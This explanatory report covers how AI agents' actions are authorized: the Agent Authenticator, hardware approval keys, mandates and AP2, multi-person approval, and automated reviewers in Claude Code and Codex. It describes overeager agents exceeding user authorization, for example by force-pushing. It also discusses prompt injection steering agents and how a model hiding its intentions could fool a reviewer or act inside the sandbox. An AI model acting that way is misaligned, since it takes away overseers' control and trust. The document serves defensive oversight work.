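WebAuthn requires a human gesture for every login, so an agent running overnight can't use it for routine calls. In November 2026, Ganesan proposed an equivalent for agents, the Agent Authenticator, which requires the gesture only for permissions and high-risk actions.

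The design separates the agent, a runtime and a signing service. It treats the agent and any program the agent starts as untrusted. The runtime launches the agent and controls its network connections. The signing service runs with different privileges, holds the agent's keys in secure hardware and decides whether to sign.

The runtime fills the role that the browser has in WebAuthn. It reads the site's address from the live encrypted connection and passes it to the signing service. Hidden text might lead the agent to contact an attacker's server, but the signing service has no key for that server, and the agent can't falsely claim to be connected to a different one.

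Each agent has a separate key for every service it uses. In the cloud, a key lasts for a single task. On a laptop, it lasts until someone revokes it or the agent's mandate expires. A mandate is a signed statement from a person that limits what the agent may do. The signing service keeps one key to identify itself and another to sign its logs. The human approver uses an ordinary passkey.

Suppose a developer's agent wants to publish a new version of a software package:

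1. The agent asks to publish, and the registry that distributes the package sends a challenge.
2. The signing service checks that the mandate covers this registry and this action, and that it hasn't expired.
3. The signing service assembles a record called AgentData. It contains the registry's address and challenge, the action, a counter, and details of the agent's key and mandate.
4. The mandate lists publishing as an action that needs approval, so the signing service sends a summary to the developer's phone.
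5. The developer approves with a passkey, which signs a hash of AgentData.
6. The signing service signs AgentData with the agent's key and attaches the developer's signature.
7. The registry checks both signatures and issues a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key.

Routine calls skip steps 4 and 5. AgentData has two flags in place of WebAuthn's presence and verification flags. One records that the action is within the mandate, and the other records that a person approved this particular action.

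AgentData includes the registry's challenge, so the hash of AgentData has the same effect as SHA-256(d ‖ n). The developer's signature is therefore valid for only one action and can be used only once. The token in step 7 must also be limited to that release.

In Ganesan's design, the registry also checks that the counter has gone up since the last request. If it hasn't, the registry treats the key as copied and revokes it. W3C is more cautious about the similar counter in WebAuthn, since a mismatch can also result from a malfunction or from signatures that arrive out of order. Signatures could easily arrive out of order when an agent makes several calls at once, so automatic revocation might lock out legitimate agents.

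### Four assurance levels

Manufacturers prove the security of their hardware in different formats, and few services could interpret them all. Ganesan's signing service converts this evidence into one of four assurance levels.

| Level | Where the agent's key is | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | In ordinary software | A key in a file |
| AL1 | In the operating system's key store, without hardware isolation, or the agent has only a cloud identity | Cloud workload identity |
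| AL2 | In dedicated secure hardware, on a computer whose other software is not isolated | TPM 2.0 chip, Apple's Secure Enclave |
| AL3 | In a protected environment that also isolates the agent's code and measures the runtime | AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX, AWS Nitro Enclaves |

A company can then write a rule such as "publishing requires AL2 and human approval" without naming any products. Ganesan expects developers' laptops to reach AL2 and suitable cloud systems to reach AL3. For older services that accept only passwords or static tokens, the signing service can obtain a token and keep it away from the model, but the service records the action at AL1 or lower.

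The levels describe the agent's key and surroundings, not the approver's. Ganesan recommends that approvers use a passkey that can't leave its device but doesn't require one. An agent at AL3 could therefore act on an approval from a passkey copied across the developer's phone, tablet and laptop. A company that cares about the human signature should set a separate minimum requirement for the approver's device.

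AL3 also doesn't protect against prompt injection, since it shows only that the expected software is running in a protected environment.

Ganesan compares the design with five real incidents and expects it would have blocked three. One is the Shai-Hulud worm, which stole developers' access tokens in 2025 and 2026 and used them to publish copies of itself in packages the victims maintained. Under the Agent Authenticator, the worm couldn't use the keys from another machine, and each release would need a person's approval. This should stop unexpected releases, but if the worm added its code to a release the developer was already about to publish, the developer might well approve it.

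These are predictions. Ganesan hasn't built a full Agent Authenticator or measured its speed, its reliability or how people use it. The security analysis is informal, although Ganesan plans to check the protocol with a mathematical tool such as Tamarin. The analysis also excludes attackers with administrator rights on a developer's machine.

### Approval products from Yubico and its partners

Companies can already buy simpler systems. In March 2026, IBM, the identity company Auth0 and Yubico presented a joint workflow for approving agents' actions. IBM's agents propose actions, and a policy engine flags the ones that need a person's approval. For those, Auth0 sends the approver a CIBA request, and if the action is high-risk, the approver taps a YubiKey.

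Kaul claims that the tap proves the approver is physically present, ties the approval to a verified identity, prevents replay and remote manipulation, and provides non-repudiation.

A tap alone supports only the first of these claims. The link to an identity requires at least a PIN or fingerprint and a reliable record of who owns the key. Kaul doesn't specify whether the YubiKey signs the details of the $500,000 transfer or only logs the approver in. IT Brief New Zealand's *Yubico, IBM & Auth0 add human checks to AI actions* (2026) calls the step "physical authentication", which suggests a login. In that case, the signature proves that the controller was present, but the company has to rely on Auth0's records for what the controller approved. A buyer should ask which data the key signs.

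A second partnership, announced on March 19, is connecting Yubico's Role Delegation Tokens to Delinea's software for managing privileged accounts (Yubico, 2026). When an agent reaches a step such as releasing code to production, a person uses a YubiKey to sign a token that states the action, its scope and its constraints. Delinea's software holds the workflow until it receives the token.

Yubico's product chief, Albert Biketi, argues that hardware attestation without enforcement is "a signature with no enforcement point", and that a policy gate without the hardware has no proof that a person was present. The argument is sound, although in WebAuthn the signed approval is called an assertion, and attestation would be the evidence that a real YubiKey made it. Yubico and Delinea planned to offer their integration to early-access customers from the second quarter of 2026.

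Yubico released its YubiKey 5.8 firmware on July 21, 2026. Its launch statement says the new keys extend passkeys from logins to "verifiable, hardware-backed authorization", including approvals of agents' actions. A news item from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, goes further, claiming that touching the key to approve an agent's database change proves that a person "consciously authorized" it.

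The main new feature for approvals is a signing extension to WebAuthn. An ordinary WebAuthn signature covers a mixture of browser and device data, so only software that understands WebAuthn can check it. With the extension, as Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* explains, the key signs exactly the bytes it receives, and standard software for digital signatures can check the result. It works like this:

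1. The user touches the YubiKey once to create a master key pair.
2. A server uses the public half to derive as many new public keys as it needs, without the YubiKey. Each one comes with a "ticket".
3. To get a signature, the server sends the data and a ticket to the user's computer, which passes them to the YubiKey. After another touch, the YubiKey recreates the matching private key, signs the data and discards the private key.
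4. Anyone with the derived public key can check the signature.

The extension makes it easier to sign contracts, software releases and approval records that outsiders need to verify. But the plain signature leaves out the site's origin and the presence and verification flags, so an auditor who has only the approval record and the signature can't tell which website requested the approval or whether anyone entered a PIN. The approval system has to add these facts to the record before the key signs it, and the auditor has to trust that system.

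The derived keys are also unlinkable, so nobody can tell from the keys alone whether two of them belong to the same device. This protects the privacy of people who show a digital identity card to different shops. A company that wants to hold approvers responsible must therefore keep its own record of which derived key belongs to whom.

The extension isn't ready for real approvals. Yubico has proposed it for the next version of WebAuthn but warns developers not to use it in production, because its algorithm and other details will change. For production signing, Yubico's *YubiKey 5.8 Early Access* directs developers to PIV, an older smart-card function. Organizations that must use keys validated under the US government's FIPS standard can't use the extension, because Yubico has kept those keys on the previous firmware. A company can still put an action's digest into an ordinary WebAuthn challenge,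 which existing keys can sign.

### The display problem and the Bybit theft

Most security keys have no screen. The controller's YubiKey receives a hash, which the controller couldn't interpret even if the key could display it. In plain WebAuthn, the browser may name the requesting site, but W3C specifies no way for it to show what the challenge represents. The controller has to read the transfer's details on a web page or in an app and trust that the key is signing the same transfer.

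This allows the false display that Schrock warns about. An attacker who controls the page can show the account ending in 4471 while sending the key a challenge derived from the account ending in 9026. Comparing digests won't reveal the fraud, because the key did sign the transfer that is about to run. The page could even tell the controller that the touch is for a login, since login and approval challenges look equally random.

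On February 21, 2025, attackers stole more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Bybit kept the funds in a digital wallet that released them only after several people had signed. According to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), the attackers altered what the signers saw, and at least three people approved a transaction they didn't intend.

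The attackers had changed the code of Safe{Wallet}, the web application that Bybit's staff used to review and sign transactions, so the staff believed they were approving a routine transfer to the usual destination. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* traces the deception to this interface. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, which attributes the theft to North Korean operatives, reports that the malicious code targeted only Bybit's wallets.

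WebAuthn's origin check would probably not have helped. It detects a fake site at the wrong address, but Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said the signers had confirmed they were on the genuine Safe{Wallet} site. Requiring several signers didn't help either, because they all relied on the same altered interface.

Zhou was the last to sign and used a hardware wallet with its own screen. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said he hadn't checked the transaction data on that screen before signing. Such a screen can therefore expose this kind of fraud only if people look at it and can understand what it shows. A long string of characters is much harder to check than "Pay $500,000 to the account ending 9026."

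### Screens that software can't alter

Google's Android includes a feature designed to solve the display problem on phones. The Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation* describes a "Trusted UI", a confirmation screen that runs in a protected part of the phone's hardware. The screen is meant to work even if an attacker has taken over Android, including its kernel, the core of the operating system.

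The payment app first creates a key that can sign only text confirmed on this screen, and the phone attests that the key has this restriction. For each transfer, the payment service sends a one-time number. The protected screen shows a message with details such as the payee, account and amount. If the controller agrees, the app gets back a block of data containing the message and the number, which it signs with the key.

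Android Developers' *ConfirmationPrompt* stresses that the service must compare the signed message with the one it expected, because the message is the only part the person approved. If an account number were in the hidden data but not in the message, the signature wouldn't show that anyone had agreed to it.

This is stronger evidence than a plain WebAuthn signature, but few companies can count on having it. Phones need dedicated hardware, and the feature may not work while accessibility services such as screen readers are running, so some approvers would need another method.

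The feature's future is also unclear. An undated change to Android's code, Android Open Source Project's *Deprecating the aidl for Android Protected Confirmation*, announced that Google was phasing the feature out because phone makers found it expensive to maintain and few app developers used it. The same note describes the more common alternatives as less secure. A later change, OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecating the aidl for Android Protected Confirmation"*, undid the first as an "inadvertent partial deprecation". The developer documentation, last updated in February 2026, has no warning that the feature is going away. The reversal may only have corrected an incomplete change, so it doesn't guarantee long-term support.

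With Secure Payment Confirmation, the browser, rather than the web page, shows the payee, the card or account being charged, and the amount in its own window. If the person agrees, the browser adds these details to the client data, and the security key signs them with the rest of that data. The challenge then only has to prevent replay.

According to W3C, neither a malicious website nor malicious code on a trusted website can get around this display. Bybit suffered the second kind of attack. A hijacked page could still request a fraudulent payment, but the browser's window would show the fraudulent payment even if the page showed a harmless one. Malware that controls the browser could falsify the window.

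The standard was written for shoppers, so it has no fields for other agent actions, such as a database deletion or a software release. Even for payments, W3C's example identifies the payee by name and web address, not by bank account. If a thief replaced only Harlow Steel's account number, the browser would still show the right name and amount.

Browser support for Secure Payment Confirmation is also limited. W3C published the current version as a draft on July 2, 2026, and can't advance it until two independent browsers have implemented it. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, lists support only on Android, Windows and Mac. A recent addition is an extra key that the browser keeps on one device, to make up for passkeys that people copy between devices. In a February email exchange with Jacobs (2026), Chromium's Darwin Yang reports that this key is available on Windows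 and Mac. According to Chromium's *Intent to Prototype*, only Chromium browsers are expected to offer the function that lets websites check for such features for the foreseeable future. YubiKey 5.8 supports Secure Payment Confirmation, but the controller would still need a suitable browser and payment service.

| Where the approver reads the details | How an attacker could show false ones |
|---|---|
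| A web page | Change the page's code |
| The browser's own window | Take over the browser or the computer |
| A protected screen on a phone | Break the phone's secure hardware |
| The signing device's own screen | Break the device |

A company without any of these screens can still use a second, independent display, as Schrock requires for the most valuable actions. An attacker would then have to falsify both displays, but the method works only if the controller compares them.

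### Consent, judgment and pressure

W3C defines user consent as agreeing to a request after reading and understanding it, and treats a gesture such as a touch as a common way to indicate consent. But the device can detect only the gesture, so a controller who touches the key out of habit after approving forty transfers that morning produces the same kind of signature as one who has read every line. The claim in the FIDO Alliance's news item that a touch proves conscious authorization is therefore too strong.

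Even with a perfect display, a signature wouldn't prove that the controller used good judgment. The controller may read the new account number, believe a forged letter saying that Harlow Steel has changed banks, and approve the transfer. Calling the supplier on a known number could expose the fraud, but the signature doesn't show whether anyone called.

People can also sign under pressure. A manager may insist that the payment go out before lunch, or a criminal may threaten the controller. The key works normally in both cases. Ganesan's analysis doesn't cover an approver who knowingly approves something harmful, and cryptography has no obvious way to detect one.

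Vendors promote signatures for non-repudiation, meaning that a dishonest employee can't deny an approval, but a signature can also count against an honest employee whom an attacker has deceived. Bybit's signers approved the transaction that emptied the wallet, and their signatures alone would make them look responsible for it. To judge approvers fairly after an incident, a company also needs a record of what their screens showed, ideally from a system that the attacker couldn't change.

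## Approval in advance, by several people, or by another model

When a controller has forty transfers to sign, an organization can reduce the number of separate decisions by having a person set limits in advance or by giving routine decisions to a second AI model. It can also ask more than one person to approve the largest transfers. Each choice affects who is responsible when something goes wrong and what an investigator can prove afterwards.

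### What a mandate contains

A person can set limits in advance with a mandate, the signed statement that the Agent Authenticator relies on. Ganesan lists the fields it needs. For an agent that buys office equipment, they could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | The buying agent, identified by a fingerprint of its key |
| Key protection | Dedicated secure hardware or better |
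| Services | Two suppliers' ordering systems |
| Permitted actions and limits | Buy monitors, up to $400 each and $3,000 in total |
| Exceptions that need fresh approval | Any monitor order over either limit |
| Delegation to other agents | Allowed |
| Expiry | Friday at 6 p.m. |

The office manager signs a hash of the mandate with an ordinary passkey. If anyone later raises a limit, the signature no longer matches.

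South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a similar document called a delegation token, built on OAuth and the related login standard OpenID Connect. The token refers to two other tokens, one identifying the person and one describing the agent. It can also give an address where a service can check whether the person has revoked it. A supplier can then confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, and check whom the agent acts for and what that person has allowed.

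Most people would find it easier to write "buy some decent monitors" than a set of precise rules. South and colleagues suggest that an LLM translate plain instructions into structured rules, which the user reviews and ordinary software enforces. In their example, a user gives an agent access to a project's folders except the financial ones, and the LLM works out which folders that means. They acknowledge that the user may overlook a subtle mistranslation, and that prompt injection could make the LLM write broader rules than the user wanted. The user therefore needs to read the translated rules carefully, because the software enforces those rather than the original instruction.

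South and colleagues recommend basing the rules on resources rather than tasks. Software can easily check whether a folder is on a list, but not whether an action is part of "drafting a financial report".

### A per-item limit and a total limit

Suppose the agent orders q monitors at a price of p dollars each, and has already spent S dollars. The software allows the order if

p ≤ 400 and S + q × p ≤ 3,000.

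It then adds the cost to S. If the order fails either test, the software asks the manager. Here the manager refuses both exceptions:

| Order | Cost | Total if bought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 monitors at $350 | $1,400 | $1,400 | Allowed |
| 1 monitor at $450 | $450 | $1,850 | Over the item limit, manager refuses |
| 3 monitors at $390 | $1,170 | $2,570 | Allowed |
| 2 monitors at $250 | $500 | $3,070 | Over the total limit, manager refuses |
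| 1 monitor at $250 | $250 | $2,820 | Allowed |

The manager makes two decisions instead of five. Without the total limit, a hijacked agent could keep buying $400 monitors until Friday, and without the item limit, it could spend the whole $3,000 on one monitor. With both limits and a fixed list of suppliers, the company can lose at most $3,000, and it would have some monitors to return.

The running total has to be in one place that the agent can't edit. If each supplier kept its own total, the agent could spend $3,000 with each of them.

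A mandate can also become outdated. If the company decides on Wednesday to close the office, the agent will keep buying monitors for it until somebody revokes the mandate or it expires. A short expiry period limits this problem, but the manager then has to sign new mandates more often.

### Authority that can only narrow

The buying agent might pass part of its job to a second agent. As with other permissions, Ganesan requires the second agent's mandate to be a subset of the first's. If P is the set of actions the first agent may take and C is the set for the second, then

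C ⊆ P,

and the second mandate can't accept weaker protection for the agent's key.

The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a model may choose how much authority to pass on, while cryptography prevents later agents from expanding that authority. A hijacked agent can therefore still pass authority to the wrong agent.

The subset rule does not limit total spending. The buying agent, whose mandate allows $3,000, could give two other agents $2,000 each. Each new mandate would be narrower than the original, but together they would allow $4,000 of spending. The company can prevent this by dividing the budget between the agents or by charging all their purchases to the same running total.

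Revoking a mandate should also cancel every mandate derived from it, but an agent may be working for two managers at once. The survey describes a system called VERA, which lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorization is still valid.

Agents in different organizations may not use the same rule format. South and colleagues describe a project management agent that asks an accounting agent for financial data and explains the limits on its access in plain English. The accounting agent replies with a structured interpretation of those limits, such as read-only access to two columns of a table. The user or the first agent approves this interpretation, and the system logs it. User approval is safer because text that has misled the first agent could also lead it to accept an overly broad interpretation.

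### Agent payments

Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for purchases made by agents. Version 0.2, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate for how it may pay. If the user is present, the user approves the final basket and payment directly. If not, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent drafts "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished order.
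2. A screen run by ordinary code, with no LLM involved, shows them to the user for approval.
3. The approved mandates include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
4. The agent chooses a product, and the shop signs the contents of the basket.
5. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that basket and presents them with the open ones.
6. The shop checks the basket against the user's limits, and the payment provider checks the payment.
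7. The shop and the payment processor return signed receipts.

According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the limits can include allowed payees, dates, an amount range and a total budget. The amount range applies to a whole payment, so it would enforce the $400 limit only if the agent paid for each monitor separately. The documentation defines the range in cents but gives an example with a maximum of "100.50". Developers should check their units, since a mistake could make a limit 100 times too high.

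If a shop or payment provider doesn't recognize a limit, it must treat the purchase as failing that limit. Otherwise, an old system could ignore a new kind of limit and let the purchase through. When a purchase fails this way, the agent can ask the user to approve it directly, according to AP2's *Agent Authorization*.

Another of AP2's safeguards is weaker because it relies on the agent, which must not use the same open mandate for another checkout unless the first was rejected. AP2 also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the payment provider should enforce this rule itself. The current version doesn't cover agents that pass mandates to other agents.

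Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates the announcement to April 28, 2026. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a format for proving what a user authorized. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group. A second group works on how users delegate actions to agents. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the two contributions as a foundation for the group to evaluate and develop further, so companies that adopt AP2 now should expect changes.

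The card industry's technical body, EMVCo, has also published a draft framework for agent payments and asked for feedback. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let shops, card issuers and payment networks see what a consumer had authorized an agent to do.

### Responsibility under a mandate

Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, expects disputes to be about what the user authorized, what the agent was allowed to do and whether the purchase stayed within those bounds. The mandates and receipts can show all three, but they can't show that the user wanted a particular purchase, because the user never saw it. If the agent stays within the limits but buys eight monitors the user finds ugly, the evidence supports the supplier.

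The strength of the evidence also depends on who signed the mandate. Under AP2, users can sign with their own digital credential, or the agent's provider can sign after recording the user's consent on its screen. If the provider signed and the user later denies having agreed, it is the provider's word against the user's.

In law, a person who authorizes a human agent is generally responsible for what the agent does with that authority. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, this can extend to acts the person never authorized, if an outsider could reasonably believe they had. South and colleagues say it is uncertain how these rules will apply to AI agents. They mention a case that Air Canada lost after arguing that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. A supplier that can check a signed mandate has less need to rely on apparent authority, and would probably find it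 harder to defend accepting an order that exceeded the mandate's limits.

South and colleagues also discuss the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted. Under the act, if two parties agree on a security procedure and one skips it, the other may be able to avoid the effects of an error the procedure would have caught. If checking mandates became such a procedure, a supplier that didn't check them could be left with the loss.

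### Two or more approvers

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, the employee who changes a supplier's bank details shouldn't also approve payments to that supplier. The same applies to agents, but giving them separate accounts isn't enough. If one agent can edit the supplier's record and another can pay the supplier, and both act on messages from the same hijacked agent, that agent controls both steps.

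Companies can also require k-of-n approval, in which any k of n eligible people must agree. The benefit depends on how independent their judgments are. The following numbers are illustrative. If each reviewer misses 30% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, two reviewers both miss

0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

Now suppose the second reviewer simply copies the first half the time. In that half, the pair misses 30%, the same as one reviewer alone. Overall, they miss

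0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 9% = 19.5%.

If one $500,000 payment in a thousand is harmful, as assumed earlier, the first reviewer prevents an expected loss of $350 per payment. An independent second reviewer prevents another $105, while one who copies the first half the time prevents half as much, $52.50.

Adding eligible approvers has a less obvious drawback. In the table below, each person still misses 30% of harmful requests and has a 90% chance of being available to answer. The middle column assumes that everyone answers and that a refusal doesn't end the request.

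| Approvals needed | Harmful requests approved | Chance that enough people are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 30% | 90% |
| 2 of 2 | 9% | 81% |
| 2 of 3 | 21.6% | 97.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 47.2% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 3 | 2.7% | 72.9% |

With five eligible people, a harmful request goes through if any two of them mistakenly approve it, so this arrangement is worse than a single reviewer. Letting any refusal end the request fixes this. The first two people to answer must then both approve, and the share of harmful requests approved returns to 9%, however many people are eligible.

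Extra reviewers also reject more harmless requests. If each wrongly rejects 5%, two independent reviewers will block 9.75% between them.

The approval system can make copying less likely by hiding the first person's answer until the second has decided. Giving them different evidence helps more. One person could compare the Harlow Steel invoice with the purchase order while the other calls the supplier. Bybit's signers had no such second source, so their mistakes were far from independent.

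Each approver should sign the same digest, and the record should include what each one saw and checked. An investigator can then tell whether the second reviewer called the supplier or just approved three seconds after the first. If no one assigns the checks, each approver may assume the other did them, and two valid signatures will make the review look more careful than it was. The organization is responsible for deciding which checks are necessary, and each approver can answer for the check they were assigned.

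### The EU's two-person rule

Under Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, an organization using a remote biometric identification system can't take any action or decision based on an identification unless at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. They must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

The rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces on camera against a database. It doesn't cover agents that pay suppliers or delete records. It also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Many of the most consequential uses of face recognition could therefore be exempt.

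According to the Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the rule exists because an incorrect match has serious consequences. The text allows both people to come from the same organization, and one of them to be the person operating the system. An operator who has already accepted the software's match may not be a very independent check on it.

The two-person rule does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on July 24, 2026, amended the AI Act's timetable. Most of the Act has applied since August 2, 2026, but *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives December 2, 2027 as the date for this category of high-risk system.

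### How an automated reviewer decides

An automated reviewer is a second model that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. It can allow a call, block it or refer it to a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a feature of this kind called auto mode. Anthropic introduced it because users accept nearly all permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it sorts tool calls:

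1. Fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, as well as narrow commands the user has already approved.
2. Edits to files inside the project go through without a review, because developers can inspect and reverse them later.
3. An LLM reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The reviewer works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block the call when in doubt. If the answer is no, it reviews the call again with step-by-step reasoning. The second stage approves many harmless calls that the first would have blocked, but also some harmful ones.

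When the reviewer blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks for human input, or ends the session if the agent is running without a user interface. A newer "hard deny" category covers actions that the reviewer is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

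Anthropic's reviewer also checks work that one agent passes to another. The second agent receives its instructions as if they came from a user, so a later review might treat all of its actions as authorized. The reviewer therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and checks the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

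*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox with limited access to files and the network. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a separate agent reviews the request. The paper stresses that this changes only the reviewer, not the sandbox's limits.

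Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions. Codex takes 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and rejects seven. Codex then finds a safer method for four of the rejected actions and asks the user about the remaining three. With manual approval, the user would have to answer all 720 requests.

### Measured error rates

Both companies have published how often their reviewers miss harmful actions. In an "overeager" action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized.

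| Reviewer | Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Artificial attacks from Apollo Research | 7%, down from 12% |
| Codex | Artificial overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Codex | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% |

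The results don't show which product is safer, because the tests were different. The sample of real overeager actions is also small. About nine misses out of 52 is consistent with a true miss rate from about 9% to 30%.

False alarms are rare. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls in the original test, compared with 8.5% for the first stage alone. OpenAI's reviewer rejected 0.9% of requests that users had approved, although users may have been wrong to approve some of them.

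Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. This is weak evidence for auto mode, because an average of only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. In the same test, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against an OpenAI model with full access, and 5.83% succeeded when that model used Codex's reviewer. Some of the attacks that the reviewer let through could have caused irreversible harm.

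Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much less favorable result. In an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous situations in software operations, auto mode missed 81% of the harmful actions. Many never reached the reviewer because the agent took them by editing files inside the project, which auto mode allows automatically. Such an edit can still be dangerous if, for example, another program reads the file and applies the new settings to a live system.

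The 81% and 11% figures are compatible, since one test used ambiguous situations and the other used clearly dangerous commands. An organization that wants to know how a reviewer will perform should test the reviewer on borderline cases from the organization's own work.

### Mistakes that agent and reviewer share

An automated reviewer is most useful when it catches mistakes the agent would miss. If the agent and the reviewer misinterpret a request in the same way, the reviewer will approve the agent's mistake. Such shared errors are more likely when the two are built on similar models or read the same misleading text.

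The effect can be large. Suppose that a reviewer makes the same mistake as the agent in a share c of harmful cases, and misses a share m of the rest. Its total miss rate is

c + (1 − c) × m.

If c = 20% and m = 10%, the reviewer misses 28% of the agent's harmful actions. These numbers are illustrative, and neither company has published an estimate of c. A test made up of artificial attacks may underestimate c, because the attacks don't come from the agent's own misunderstandings.

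The misses in Anthropic's original test suggest that the problem is real. In most of those it examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might force-push, which overwrites the project's history. Both the agent and the reviewer have read too much into the instruction. Anthropic has tried changing the reviewer's instructions but hasn't found a solution whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

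To make the reviewer more independent, Anthropic shows it only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, leaving out the agent's explanations and the tool results. This prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer to approve an action, and hidden text on a web page can't reach the reviewer directly. The reviewer did worse at catching overeager actions when Anthropic included the omitted material. But without that material, the reviewer sometimes can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have looked it up or invented it.

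A separate reviewer also has a different goal from the agent. Trębacz and colleagues point out that an agent trained to finish tasks may treat an approval requirement as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to judge whether the action should run. But they warn that the reviewer can be misled and isn't designed to stop a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

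### Responsibility for a model's decision

A reviewing model can't be disciplined or sued, so responsibility stays with people. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes switching auto mode off for sensitive work on live systems and checking every tool call by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he says. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

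An organization should decide in advance who owns the reviewer's rules, who may change them, and who is responsible for its mistakes. Otherwise, the developer who started the agent may be blamed for an action that someone else's settings allowed and that no person saw.

Approval by a model also leaves different evidence than approval by a person. A useful record would include the tool call, everything the reviewing model read, its decision and reasons, and the versions of the model and rules, because the same model may give a different answer if an investigator reruns the check. The record can show that the company's software allowed the action under its rules at the time, but not that any person agreed to it.

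## How well people judge approval requests

A person's approval is worth more than a model's only if the person notices when a request is wrong. Earlier examples assumed that reviewers catch 70% of harmful requests. In recent experiments, reviewers caught about 14% to 76%, depending on the task, the approval screen and how rare the harmful requests were.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

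The largest experiment was part of the testing for Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

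Of 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command, while the automated reviewer blocked it in 937 of the same 1,053 cases. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many requests, most of them harmless. Some of the drop may instead occur because people who click quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt.

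The testers would have added little as a second check. They blocked only six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16, so the commands it missed were apparently harder for people too.

Anthropic sells the automated reviewer, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also risked nothing, and developers protecting their own projects may be more careful. On the other hand, the test placed a single dangerous command in a long run of ordinary ones, which is closer to real work than most experiments are.

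Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, as Anthropic advises.

### One threat in three

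*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, analyzes a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed one threat in three. This is probably the source of Kunal Ganglani's claim, in an August 2026 post, that people miss about a third of risky commands when given approve-or-reject prompts.

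| Type of threat | Missed |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive commands | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | 33.4% |
| Reading credentials and other files outside the task | 35.0% |

No category has a miss rate above 35%, so players probably missed a little under a third of all threats. The claim fairly describes the game, but it is weak evidence of how often people miss threats at work. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew to look for them. Time pressure may also have made them less careful.

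Players varied widely around the average. About 35% caught every threat, but some did so by blocking nearly everything. Only 21% caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands, and 7% approved every prompt. In 45% of cases, players blocked a routine command that clears old build files.

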